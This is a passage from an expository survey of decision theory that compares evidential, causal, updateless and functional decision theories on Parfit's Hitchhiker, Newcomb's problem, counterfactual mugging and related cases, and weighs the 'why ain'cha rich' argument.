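Both lines give the value of learning her policy (its news value), and they differ only in the x. The first gives that value when she already knows x, and the second when she doesn't. For someone in town, having the policy of paying there amounts to paying, so the first line gives the same values as the earlier formula for actions.

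At the cash machine, the traveller therefore ignores the fact that she has arrived when she calculates what to do. Paying is worth −$10,990 and refusing −$990,000, as in the desert, so she pays. She can foresee this when the driver questions her, so she can honestly promise to pay, and she gets the ride 99 times in 100 without a bank order or a blindfold.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because her policy can prescribe different actions for different observations. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the driver works for a charity that gives everyone a ride, and that if he does, he tells her so on arrival.

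- Always pay: −$9,991
- Pay unless the ride turns out to be charity: −$9,891
- Always refuse: −$891,000

The second policy is best, so she keeps her money if she learns that the ride was free for everyone. Her policy is not evidence about whether the driver works for a charity, so she can respond to that news as ordinary EDT would. The two versions of EDT recommend different actions only when her policy is evidence about what she will observe, such as whether she reaches town.

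### The same rule in other cases

In the scandal version of XOR blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein's trading program can expect the following losses under each policy.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | Message arrives, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Policy of refusing | No message, loses nothing | Message arrives, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

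Once the message arrives, ordinary EDT compares only the two cells containing the message, and pays because $100 million is a smaller loss than $150 million. Policy-level EDT compares all four cells. A scandal is equally likely in both rows, so the program refuses, because a policy of paying wouldn't make a scandal less likely and would lose $100 million almost every time.

The homeowner also refuses to pay. Carlsmith imagines the termite predictor repeating the procedure every day. A homeowner who pays gets many letters, but if she stopped paying, the letters would arrive only as often as houses have termites.

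Policy-level EDT still recommends paying in response to some unpleasant letters. In Carlsmith's variant of the case, each year the predictor puts termites in the houses of people who would refuse to pay, then writes to everyone. A policy of paying costs $1,000 a year and a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000, so the homeowner should pay under both policy-level and ordinary EDT. A follower of CDT reasons that paying can't change whether her house already has termites, so she keeps her $1,000 and gets termites every year.

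With an ordinary threat, choosing a policy instead of an action can change the answer from paying to refusing, the reverse of its effect in Parfit's Hitchhiker. In Soares and Fallenstein's virus case, the researcher releases the virus only if she is confident that the program will pay to deactivate it. Once the virus is out, paying loses $100 million and refusing loses at least $150 million, so the program pays under both EDT and CDT. But a program with a policy of refusing never faces the virus. Under policy-level EDT, the program therefore compares losing $100 million with losing nothing, and refuses.

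John, the prisoner in the torture case, also keeps his money. Before any light flashes, he has a 50% chance of torture whether or not his policy is to pay when he sees red. If all 2,000 imaginary prisoners pay, red lights appear 2,180 times, so a policy of paying costs an average of $1.09 per prisoner and changes nothing else. This calculation doesn't depend on how confident John should be of torture when he sees a red light, so the dispute over the Relevance Limiting Thesis makes no difference to what he does.

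Conitzer's bets fail for the same reason. Before the experiment, Beauty can see that accepting every bet guarantees a loss of 2. If she accepts the first bet and refuses the later ones, she gains 22 or loses 20 with equal probability, for an average gain of 1. Refusing the later bets is the best policy, and she keeps to it when she wakes in a white room.

### The cost in the smoking lesion

In all these cases, the agent does better by setting an observation aside. The smoking lesion may be different, because the tickle defence relied on the smoker noticing her own craving. In the population described earlier, smokers do far worse than abstainers overall, but $1,000 better than abstainers who match them on craving. If policy-level EDT makes her choose as if she did not yet know whether she had the craving, she can use only the overall comparison, so she abstains.

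Whether this happens depends on what counts as an observation. Suppose she treats the craving as one. She then has four policies: always smoke, smoke only with the craving, smoke only without it, or never smoke. If the lesion gives people cravings but doesn't influence how they respond to them, none of these policies is evidence about the lesion. Always smoking is worth $501,000 and never smoking is worth $500,000, so she smokes. Forgetting the craving has done her no harm.

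The harm returns if she treats her desires as part of who she is and considers only two policies, "smoke" and "abstain". It also returns if the lesion influences which of the four policies a person has, because learning her policy is then bad news about the lesion before she learns anything about her cravings.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a similar problem with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent may meet a kitten and have to decide whether to pet it. Before that, it can pay a doctor to test for the parasite, which the doctor can safely remove. The paper compares two ways of extending EDT to an agent that acts repeatedly. An action-evidential agent uses only its next action as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent also uses all the actions it would take later.

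The policy-evidential agent notices that it wouldn't pet a kitten, though it may never meet one. This is evidence that it doesn't have the parasite, so it doesn't see the doctor. For example, suppose half of all agents have the parasite, which lowers their utility by 100, and seeing the doctor lowers it by 30. Suppose also that 80% of infected agents would pet a kitten, compared with 20% of the rest. An agent that ignores what it would do with a kitten expects to lose 50 if it goes untreated, so it sees the doctor. An agent that takes into account that it wouldn't pet a kitten puts its chance of infection at 20% and expects to lose only 20, so it stays at home.

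The action-evidential agent does better because it draws no conclusion about the parasite until it meets a kitten. Neither evidential agent will pet the kitten. A causal agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten, which Everitt and colleagues count as the best result. Demski's objection to the smoking lesion applies here too, since an agent that knows all EDT agents leave kittens alone has little reason to treat its own restraint as evidence that it is healthy. But if petting kittens does correlate with infection for the agent, evaluating whole policies gives it more opportunities to be misled.

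### Which theories pay, and why

Despite its name, the policy-evidential version is not updateless. Everitt and colleagues calculate the probability of the agent's next observation as follows.

- Action-evidential: P(next observation | history, next action)
- Policy-evidential: P(next observation | history, next action, later policy)

Both formulas include the history, which is everything the agent has done and observed so far. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can look into the opaque box first, both kinds of agent would take both boxes after looking, so they avoid looking. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the history includes the ride once the agent is in town, so both would refuse to pay.

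Everitt and colleagues ask whether a policy-evidential agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rained. It could not, because the theory allows only policies that the agent would still prefer when the time came. Once it was raining, the improbable action would usually not be the best one. The same requirement rules out paying in town. If the traveller would abandon a plan to pay once she reached the cash machine, she can't count that plan as evidence that the driver will rescue her.

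The forum post *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* separates two questions that are easy to confuse here. The first is what an agent should suppose when she considers an act, which EDT, CDT and functional decision theory (FDT) answer differently. The second is how her choices at different times should fit together, and the post distinguishes four kinds of agent by their answers to it.

- A naive agent plans without allowing for a later change of mind. She would promise sincerely, get the ride and then refuse. The standard story excludes her by making the traveller foresee her own conduct.
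- A sophisticated agent predicts what she will later choose and plans around it. This is the ordinary follower of EDT, who knows she will refuse and would buy the bank order if she could.
- A resolute agent updates her beliefs but carries out the plan she made earlier. She pays because she decided to in the desert.
- An updateless agent chooses a policy from a standpoint before the observation. She pays even if she never made a plan.

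Resolute and updateless agents both pay the driver, but they differ in the transparent Newcomb problem if they first hear the rules while looking at a full box. A resolute agent has no earlier plan to keep, so her resoluteness gives her no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. An updateless agent still has a reason to leave it, because she can work out which policy would have been best before she looked.

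Meacham's theory is also updateless in this sense. He calls it cohesive decision theory, or "committal" decision theory in an earlier draft. It ranks comprehensive strategies, each of which says what to do in every decision problem the agent might face. In the evidential version, the value of a strategy s is:

Σ P₀(w | s) × U₀(w)

Here w is a complete way the world might be, and P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. This is policy-level EDT applied to a whole life. In the causal version, the weight is instead the probability that w would come about if she followed s. Meacham stresses that neither version requires willpower, foresight or any actual past commitment.

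The evidential and causal versions can disagree. Meacham considers a predictor who forecasts the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem before she is born, when nothing she does can influence the forecast. If the driver had decided about the traveller that early, the evidential version would still recommend paying, since people who pay nearly always get the ride, while the causal version would recommend refusing.

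Meacham's strategies also take the agent's current desires as an input. A strategy can therefore specify what a smoker should do if she loves smoking, and the lesion poses no problem for the theory as long as it affects her desires but not her strategy.

Wei Dai had proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. His agent thinks of itself as a computation and chooses what that computation should output. Meacham's theory doesn't use this idea. In 2015, Everitt and colleagues wrote that updateless decision theory had not yet been explicitly formalised. If the agent conditions on its own output, the theory relies on news value and is a form of EDT, but there are other ways to suppose a different output.

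Carlsmith suspects that any attractive form of EDT will need something like "follow the policy you would have wanted to commit to". He doesn't tie this advice to EDT, though, and points out that someone with purely causal instincts could also want to commit to taking one box, at least from some standpoints, without believing she can control the past.

FDT gives the same answer about the hitchhiker for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6,288 + 1,048. Neither influences the other, but if one shows 7,336, the other almost certainly will too, because both results depend on the same arithmetic. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence".

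The hitchhiker does both calculations herself. In the desert, she works out what she would do at the cash machine, and the driver reads the answer in her face. At the cash machine, she works it out again. If her decision procedure had produced "refuse" in town, it would also have produced "refuse" in the desert. Under FDT, she therefore compares the whole course of events in which her procedure's answer is "pay", worth −$10,990, with the one in which it is "refuse", worth −$990,000, and she pays. When she supposes that the answer is "refuse", she must also suppose that she never reached town, even though she is there. If she held fixed that she was in town, the two answers would differ only by $1,000, and she would refuse.

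FDT does not use news value. Whether someone has the lesion doesn't depend on her decision procedure, so a follower of FDT smokes even if people with the lesion are more likely to have a policy of smoking. She doesn't need the tickle defence or any knowledge of her own cravings, but she does need an account of which facts depend on her decision procedure, and it is not always clear which facts do.

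*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a difficult case for FDT, in which the predictor sorts people into categories by how earlier participants behaved. Such a predictor doesn't model anyone's decision procedure, so perhaps FDT gives no reason to take one box. But the earlier participants had decision procedures too, and a follower of FDT could imagine that if hers had a different output, theirs would have as well, changing the predictor's records. The paper calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical" and suggests that FDT applies most clearly when the predictor simulates the agent's thinking.

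| Theory | Pays in town? | Uses news value? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EDT | No | Yes |
| Action-evidential and policy-evidential versions | No | Yes |
| Policy-level EDT | Yes | Yes |
| Cohesive theory, evidential version | Yes | Yes |
| Cohesive theory, causal version | Yes, if her strategy can influence the driver | No |
| Dai's updateless theory | Yes | Depends on the formulation |
| Carlsmith's advice | Yes, from a standpoint before the ride | Left open |
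| FDT | Yes | No |

### How far back to go

Suppose a driver ignores the traveller's face and decides by her occupation, because he has found that nurses nearly always pay. A nurse in the desert who knows this can already be confident of a ride. Her policy is no further evidence about whether she will get one, so she should choose a policy of refusing to pay, even if she uses the probabilities she has in the desert. But if she evaluates policies as though she didn't know her occupation, a policy of paying is evidence that she is a nurse, and it may have the higher expected utility. Policy-level EDT therefore gives no definite advice until we specify how much she should forget.

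Choosing a policy from an even earlier point can also reverse the answer in the standard case. Suppose that at birth the traveller has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a face-reading driver in a desert. She has the same chance of meeting an eccentric who can tell what she would do and gives $2,000,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay a rescuer. From that standpoint, a policy of paying gains about $0.98 on average because of the driver and loses $2 because of the eccentric, so she should refuse. By the time she is in the desert, she may know that the eccentric doesn't exist, but if she is an updateless agent who starts from birth, she still refuses and probably dies.

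Carlsmith asks whether we should go back to childhood, or to before birth, when the agent is "an innocent platonic soul" who may not even know basic facts about logic. He adds that the right standpoint may never have existed, because we may want the agent to remember how a predictor behaves while forgetting something she learned years earlier.

Meacham considers several ways of choosing the initial probabilities. They could be the first probabilities the agent ever had, though it seems arbitrary to give those special authority. They could also be the ones she ought to have with no evidence at all, or the initial probabilities of an ideal person in her situation. He also offers a version for an agent who isn't sure what her initial probabilities were. It averages over the ones she now thinks she might have had, and uses her current utilities.

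People often ask Meacham why it would be reasonable for someone to act on her initial probabilities when she has better ones now. He replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by her current probabilities. He thinks we should judge a decision rule by whether its advice is intuitively correct, and he admits that his own rule's advice sometimes isn't. One of his examples is an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, even though she will probably drink once she is there.

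Keeping to old probabilities is also risky if they were poor ones. A commenter on the forum post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* agrees that updateless choice is exactly what you need if you only want to do as well as possible by a given set of initial probabilities, but thinks there are other reasons against it. An agent could compromise by forgetting only some of what it has learned. The traveller might set aside her arrival in town but keep everything she knew in the desert, including that there is no eccentric. This gives the intended answer, but we chose the cut-off with that answer in mind.

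### Accepting a known loss

An updateless traveller at the cash machine is certain of the outcome of each option, and chooses the one that leaves her $1,000 poorer. This violates a principle that MacAskill (2019) calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the outcome of each option should choose the best one. Ordinary EDT and CDT both satisfy it.

The traveller who pays is alive because she is the sort of person who pays. In counterfactual mugging, another of Carlsmith's cases, the agent gets no such benefit from being disposed to pay. A very accurate predictor called Omega picks a distant digit of pi without knowing whether it is odd or even. If it is odd, Omega will ask the agent for $1,000. If it is even, Omega will give her $1,000,000, but only if she would have paid had it been odd. The digit turns out to be odd, so Omega asks for the $1,000.

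Before she knew the digit, a policy of paying had an expected value of (0.5 × $1,000,000) − (0.5 × $1,000) = $499,500. An updateless agent chooses her policy from that earlier standpoint, so she pays. She gets nothing in return, because the million was available only if the digit was even. If Omega made the same offer about the same digit every morning, she would pay every morning, because always paying still looks best from the standpoint where the digit might be even.

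The stakes are higher when the policy is a threat. Carlsmith imagines someone with a button that would destroy the world, and aliens who want to invade it intact and will stay away if they predict that she would press the button. Suppose freedom is worth 100 to her, life under the aliens 10 and the end of the world 0, and the aliens predict correctly 99% of the time. Pressing the button if they invade has an expected value of 99 as a policy, while not pressing it has an expected value of 10.9. She therefore adopts the first policy, and if the aliens mispredict and invade, she destroys the world even though it is too late to deter them.

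Carlsmith doesn't regard such results as decisive against updateless choice. He notes that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem have already accepted part of what it requires. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whatever it contained, and the agent knows this without asking. If she takes one box, she ignores advice that she would follow under Guaranteed Payoffs if she could see the contents herself. A follower of ordinary EDT can reply that she can't see them, and that she stops taking one box as soon as she can. The hitchhiker reaches the equivalent point when she recognises the town.

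## Whether being left in the desert counts against the theory

Travellers who follow EDT nearly always die in the desert, while those who would pay nearly always survive. This counts against EDT only if we should judge a theory of rational choice by how well its followers do. Many defenders of EDT can't easily reject that standard, because they rely on it to argue against CDT.

### The argument from riches

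In Newcomb's problem, people who take only the opaque box usually win a million dollars, and people who take both boxes usually win a thousand. In 1981, Lewis reported that one-boxers had begun taunting two-boxers with "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) quotes a version of this argument by Ahmed and Price, which runs roughly as follows.

1. On average, taking one box pays more than taking both.
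2. Everyone can see this.
3. So taking one box foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), thinks it begs the question to assume that people should choose the option with the highest average return given that they choose it, because that is EDT's own rule. He prefers to read the argument as an inference to the best explanation. On this reading, the best explanation for why one-boxers end up richer is that they choose rationally.

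Wells offers a different explanation, using a case he calls Bluecomb. An observer puts the million in the opaque box only for people who appear to have blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people happen to take one box and everyone else takes both. The one-boxers get rich, but they would have been $1,000 richer by taking both. Even EDT recommends taking both here, since people know the colour of their own eyes. The one-boxers did well because they had better opportunities, and Wells thinks the same is true in Newcomb's problem. Gallow's two-boxer, Chloe, similarly concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have.

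In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz imagines giving a dinner for decision theorists. Followers of CDT choose from a five-star menu, while followers of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but this is no evidence that CDT is true.

According to Schwarz, Ahmed agrees that taking both boxes would bring in more money whatever the opaque box contains, but thinks this is irrelevant. Ahmed has also argued that two-boxers can't excuse their poverty by saying they never had the opportunity to win more if they accept a common view of Frankfurt cases, a kind of example from the debate about free will.

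### The same argument in the desert

A critic of EDT can make the same argument about stranded travellers.

1. Travellers who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and those who would refuse lose $990,000.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So payers foreseeably do better than refusers.
4. So EDT commits its followers to being in the group that foreseeably does worse.

A defender of EDT will want to compare only the 990 payers and 10 refusers who reach town, among whom the refusers are $1,000 better off. But a two-boxer can narrow the comparison in a similar way in Newcomb's problem. People who take both boxes are $1,000 better off than those who take one, both among people whose opaque box is full and among people whose opaque box is empty. The defender therefore needs a reason to narrow the comparison in Parfit's Hitchhiker but not in Newcomb's problem.

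Ahmed's reason, according to Schwarz, is that we should compare people who have the same information when they choose. Newcomb's players don't know what is in the box, so they all belong in one group. The travellers in town know they have arrived, so they belong in a different group from those still in the desert. Schwarz would instead compare people for whom all the relevant facts outside their control are the same. Supporters of functional decision theory (FDT) seem to compare everyone who faces the same general type of problem, whatever they have seen.

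| Who is in the comparison | Newcomb's problem | Parfit's Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who faces the problem | One-boxers are $979,000 ahead | Payers are $979,010 ahead |
| People with the same information | One-boxers are $979,000 ahead | In town, refusers are $1,000 ahead |
| People with the same facts outside their control | Two-boxers are $1,000 ahead | In town, refusers are $1,000 ahead |

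EDT's verdicts match the second row in both problems, so its defenders can consistently use the argument from riches against CDT and still say that the traveller should refuse. But they have to justify using that row, and Schwarz objects that judging a choice by its average return among people with the same information amounts to assuming EDT. He admits that he has no neutral argument for his own row either, and thinks FDT's supporters have none for theirs. He concludes that arguments of this kind "always beg the question".

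### Arntzenius and the baseball bets

Arntzenius tried to turn the argument from riches against EDT. In the baseball bets described earlier, a predictor's message leads followers of EDT to bet on the Red Sox, who usually lose. He claimed that followers of CDT keep betting on the Yankees and do better.

In *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”* (circulated in 2011, published in 2012), Ahmed and Price object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong bets and that the example is subtly incoherent. Wells agrees about the averages. EDT seems to recommend the worse bet only if we combine the advice it gives after the predictor speaks with the average returns expected beforehand.

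A defender of EDT can say the same about the hitchhiker. EDT recommends refusing to pay only once she is in town, where people who refuse do better than people who pay, so it never recommends an act that she expects to turn out worse than another available to her.

Wells also finds a problem with the claim that a follower of CDT always bets on the Yankees, which assumes that she has no beliefs about how she will bet. Suppose she hears that she will lose. The Yankees then win only if she bets on the Red Sox:

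P(Yankees win | she loses) = 1 − P(she bets on the Yankees | she loses)

CDT recommends the Yankees only if the left side is above two-thirds, so she must think it less than one-third likely that she will bet on them. But if CDT recommends the Yankees and she knows that she follows CDT, she should expect to bet on them. She therefore can't count on always betting on the Yankees, and like a follower of EDT, she would pay a small fee to silence the predictor.

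The hitchhiker's case doesn't have this flaw. A traveller can be confident that she would pay, and payers still do better overall. Of these objections, only Ahmed and Price's complaint about averaging over the wrong group helps EDT in the desert.

Arntzenius, in *No Regrets* (2008), also has an objection that doesn't depend on who ends up richest. He thinks that learning something should not change how desirable an act seems in a way you could have foreseen. He imagines a friend with your beliefs and values who learns something and can advise you how to act, but isn't allowed to tell you what they learned. He argues that you should surely follow that advice, and so should trust your better-informed future self in the same way.

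The traveller violates this principle. In the desert, she would much rather learn that she is a payer, but she knows that once she finds out whether the driver will take her, paying will no longer look better. According to Arntzenius, CDT avoids such reversals if we define the possible causal situations finely enough. CDT never treats the later payment as a reason to expect the ride. But a traveller who follows CDT also dies in the desert, so satisfying his principle does not save her.

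### Giving everyone the same opportunities

Wells accepts that followers of CDT do badly in Newcomb's problem only because they have worse opportunities. He therefore looks for a case in which everyone has the same opportunities and followers of EDT still end up poorer.

In his example, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has forecast which she will do, and has set a light according to these rules:

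- If the box contains the cheque and the forecast is that she will take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box contains the invoice and the forecast is that she will pay for it, the light is off.
- Otherwise, the predictor tosses another coin to set the light.

She sees the light before choosing unless she pays $2,000 not to. Under EDT, the approximate values of her two options are:

| | Paying $3,000 for the box | Taking it for free |
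|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the light | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| Light on | $2,900 | $2,700 |
| Light off | −$3,700 | −$3,900 |

If the light is on, an agent's paying for the box is evidence that the predictor expected her to pay, in which case the light could be on only if the box contained the cheque. Similar reasoning favours paying when the light is off. A follower of EDT foresees that she would waste $3,000 if she saw the light, so she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing it and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT takes the box for free whether the light is on or off, and gains $1,000 on average.

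Wells thinks this refutes EDT, because the coin gives everyone the same chance of getting the cheque. Followers of EDT can't defend the theory by saying that they lose only because they can't bind themselves, since followers of CDT can't bind themselves either and still do better.

By Wells's standard, the hitchhiker's case doesn't count against EDT. The driver rescues almost only people who will pay, so those who would keep the $1,000 rarely get the opportunity. Wells discusses an agent who looks into Newcomb's opaque box and then takes only that box, even when she could have both. She ends up richer than anyone else, but he calls her behaviour insane and attributes her success to "golden opportunities". He would presumably say the same about a traveller who pays.

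Ahmed replied to Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He argues that Wells's example could describe any of four decision problems, and that in each, followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT. He also claims to have a case in which followers of CDT do worse than followers of EDT despite having the same opportunities.

One of Ahmed's objections, as Weatherson explains it, is that followers of the two theories are not in equivalent situations when they decide whether to pay the $2,000. Each knows which theory she will follow after seeing the light, so they have different evidence about what will happen. The same could be said of the desert, where a payer and a refuser know different things about what they would do in town. But Weatherson points out that the objection also applies to Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer expects the opaque box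 to be full and a two-boxer expects it to be empty. If this difference makes comparisons unfair, the original argument against CDT is unfair too.

Weatherson has his own case in which EDT does worse, and it avoids Ahmed's objection. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has predicted the player's strategy then tries to guess how the coin landed. After heads, every theory recommends "Up". After tails, EDT recommends "Down", which will probably earn 44, compared with 34 for "Up", while Gallow's version of CDT recommends "Up".

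An EDT player's announcements reveal how the coin landed, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A player who follows Gallow's theory always announces "Up", so the demon has to guess at random. She averages 127, mainly because she gets 400 if the coin lands heads and the demon guesses wrong.

If that prize of 400 were less than 60, EDT would do better on average. But the prize is irrelevant to the only decision on which the theories differ, which is what to do after tails. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently use the argument from riches, because they would be judging EDT by payoffs that, according to EDT, are irrelevant to the choice.

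EDT also recommends refusing in town however bad it would have been to be left in the desert. But refusers do worse on average only if being left is worse than losing about $1,010. If it were merely inconvenient, as bad as losing $500, payers would lose the equivalent of $995 on average and refusers $495. Weatherson leaves open whether the argument from riches could support a theory, such as FDT, that does take such payoffs into account.

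### Parfit's case for refusing

Someone who thinks the traveller should refuse can explain her fate like this.

1. Once she is in town, paying costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing.
2. It is irrational to do what one knows will be worse by one's own standards.
3. So it is irrational for her to pay.
4. The driver left her behind because of her disposition to refuse.
5. It can be rational to acquire a disposition even though it is irrational to act on it.
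6. So her being left behind doesn't show that it would have been rational to pay.

The philosopher David Gauthier rejected the fifth premise. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that people who can partly tell how others are disposed to act will make agreements only with those disposed to keep them, so it is in our interests to have this disposition. According to Gauthier, an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is best for us to have. He concluded that it is rational to keep an agreement even when breaking it would be better for us.

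In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit replies with a story about two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. The first has a bomb and keeps making threats to enslave the second, who manages to become someone who ignores threats. This usually protects the second. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second gives him a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational for the second to refuse to hand over the coconut and die.

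Gauthier later required that the agent still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit therefore adds to his example that ignoring threats once saved the man's life, and that a rescue party has just landed. The revised view still implies that the man should ignore a threat and die rather than give up a coconut. To avoid this, Gauthier could say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while it is in one's interests to have it. But then a traveller who became trustworthy in the desert could rationally break her promise in town, where being trustworthy only costs her money. Parfit thinks Gauthier shows at most that trustworthiness is in our interests while we are negotiating agreements, not when we have to keep them.

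In Parfit's other main example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who knows what it does, sees that threats are now useless. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them does him no good, since the robber was already convinced. But the act results from a disposition that was best for him to have, so on Gauthier's view it is rational. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

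Gauthier also argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy, the acts it requires can't be irrational. Parfit replied that only the disposition is needed for the policy to succeed, and the acts were "unwelcome side-effects". In the same way, the driver needs to detect the traveller's willingness to pay, but he has already driven her to town by the time she hands over the money.

Even if we would be better off believing Gauthier's view, that would not show that it is true. A demon might reward people for believing that only agents who are called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie can act rationally. People would then benefit from believing this, but the belief would still be false.

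In town, EDT recommends the same act as the self-interest theory that Parfit is defending. His argument is about whether the hitchhiker's death bears on what is rational to do in town, and it doesn't depend on how news value works.

Anyone who defends EDT by saying that the driver rewards an irrational disposition must accept that a traveller can be rational throughout and die as a result. It might even be wise for her to take a pill that would make her pay irrationally. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can also make this defence, since they can say the same of the predictor. To deny it to them, a defender of EDT has to justify grouping people by what they know when comparing how well they do.

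### The case for paying

Yudkowsky and Soares think that being left in the desert counts against evidential decision theory, and that it is no excuse to say the driver penalises a rational disposition.

1. The driver responds only to what the traveller would do in town, not to the theory that leads her to do it.
2. Before the ride, everyone agrees that it would be best for her to commit herself to paying.
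3. A theory of rational choice should recommend what she would have committed herself to, whether or not she had the chance.
4. So it should recommend paying.

The first premise distinguishes the driver from Schwarz's dinner host, who serves bad food to anyone who endorses EDT, whatever they would choose from the menu. A follower of EDT who had somehow become willing to pay would get the ride as often as anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in that problem. They think FDT does at least as well as its rivals in all such problems. They also imagine parents hiding decision theory textbooks from their children, for fear that the children will adopt the "correct" theory and do worse. They suggest that a correct theory surely wouldn't have this effect.

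In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says this definition of fairness is ambiguous. If fairness only requires that the agent's behaviour be evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal theorist can say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because what the agent wins depends partly on what is already in the box. In town, she could likewise say that the traveller's fate depended on the driver's decision. Schwarz finds a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

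Schwarz also notes that FDT closely resembles Gauthier's proposal, but not all of Parfit's objections to that proposal apply to FDT. The best policy for the father would be to take the drug and leave his manuscripts alone, so a theory that ranks policies need not call burning them rational. The coconut story is a harder objection for such a theory to answer. If ignoring every threat is the best policy, and the man with the bomb makes a threat anyway, the theory recommends ignoring him and dying.

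*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) presents a similar case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. A predictor that is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times has put a bomb in Left if and only if it forecast that she would take Right. She can see the bomb in Left, and a note explains that the predictor expected her to take Right. MacAskill says FDT recommends taking Left and burning to death. Under EDT and CDT, she takes Right and pays the $100.

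Before she looks, a policy of taking Left almost certainly saves her $100, much as a policy of paying the driver almost certainly gets the traveller home. Anyone who defends paying because it is the better policy must either accept death in Bomb or explain why the cases differ. One commenter says the answer depends on what the predictor's simulation of her saw. If it saw no bomb, her policy can be to take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one.

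Demski replies that nobody should describe a decision problem without saying how agents come to be in it. We should then judge a policy by how it does across all the ways things could have gone, including the overwhelmingly likely case in which Left is empty. This standard is clear, but someone who thinks the traveller should refuse to pay will reject it, because it counts possibilities that the traveller now knows to be false.

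### Doubts about judging theories by results

MacAskill also questions what it means to say that one theory "gets the most utility". The claim could be about acts, people's characters, or the procedures people use to make decisions. Chess players win by checkmating their opponents, but they play better if they follow rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a theory can be right about which acts are rational even if people who try to follow it do badly. MacAskill takes EDT and CDT to be standards for judging acts, so showing that another procedure would make an agent richer doesn't refute them.

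The best procedure also depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent would want her child to follow something else. MacAskill thinks that in practice the best procedure for a person would be a collection of rough rules, because nobody has time to calculate expected utilities for every choice.

MacAskill proposes judging everything separately by its expected utility, and he mentions Parfit's Hitchhiker as a case where this helps. On this approach, it is best to be the sort of person who pays, even though the best act once in town is to refuse. He thinks this is consistent because the disposition to pay and the act of paying are different things, and only the disposition is rational. He prefers to combine the approach with CDT, but a follower of EDT could say the same about the traveller.

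Demski's more precise measure is expected utility according to the probabilities the agent had before the problem began. MacAskill objects that this measure would have you choose an avocado sandwich if you used to expect to prefer avocado, even after you've found that you prefer hummus. Demski replies that the best policy by the earlier probabilities is to choose whichever you turn out to prefer. This answers the sandwich objection, but it doesn't show that the traveller's earlier probabilities should determine what she does in town.

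Schwarz agrees that how well an agent does depends on how we measure success. An engineer who wanted to build an agent that did well over its whole life would consider how its dispositions affected the choices it faced. But she could change what the agent cares about instead of its decision theory. If she gave the traveller a sense of gratitude worth $1,001, the traveller would pay under either EDT or CDT, so the driver would give the traveller a ride. Schwarz thinks an agent who follows CDT and cares about others would do well in a world like ours.

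Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT seems to make people's lives worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended not having children, the man might never have been born, so FDT recommends that he have them even though they will make him miserable. One commenter objects that the story would be inconsistent if every generation had reasoned this way with certainty, but Schwarz replies that he didn't assume certainty. The same commenter accepts that people could punish agents for following FDT, but says that no theory could protect its followers from being punished for following it.

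Schwarz prefers to test theories on a wide range of decision problems, without asking how the agents came to face them. In this test, a traveller already in town gets no credit for being the kind of person drivers rescue, so refusing to pay scores higher. Schwarz admits that he can't prove this is the better test.

If Schwarz is right that judging a decision theory by how well its followers fare always begs the question, the traveller's death is no evidence against EDT. But EDT's defenders then lose one of their main arguments against CDT, which is that one-boxers end up with millions in Newcomb's problem.
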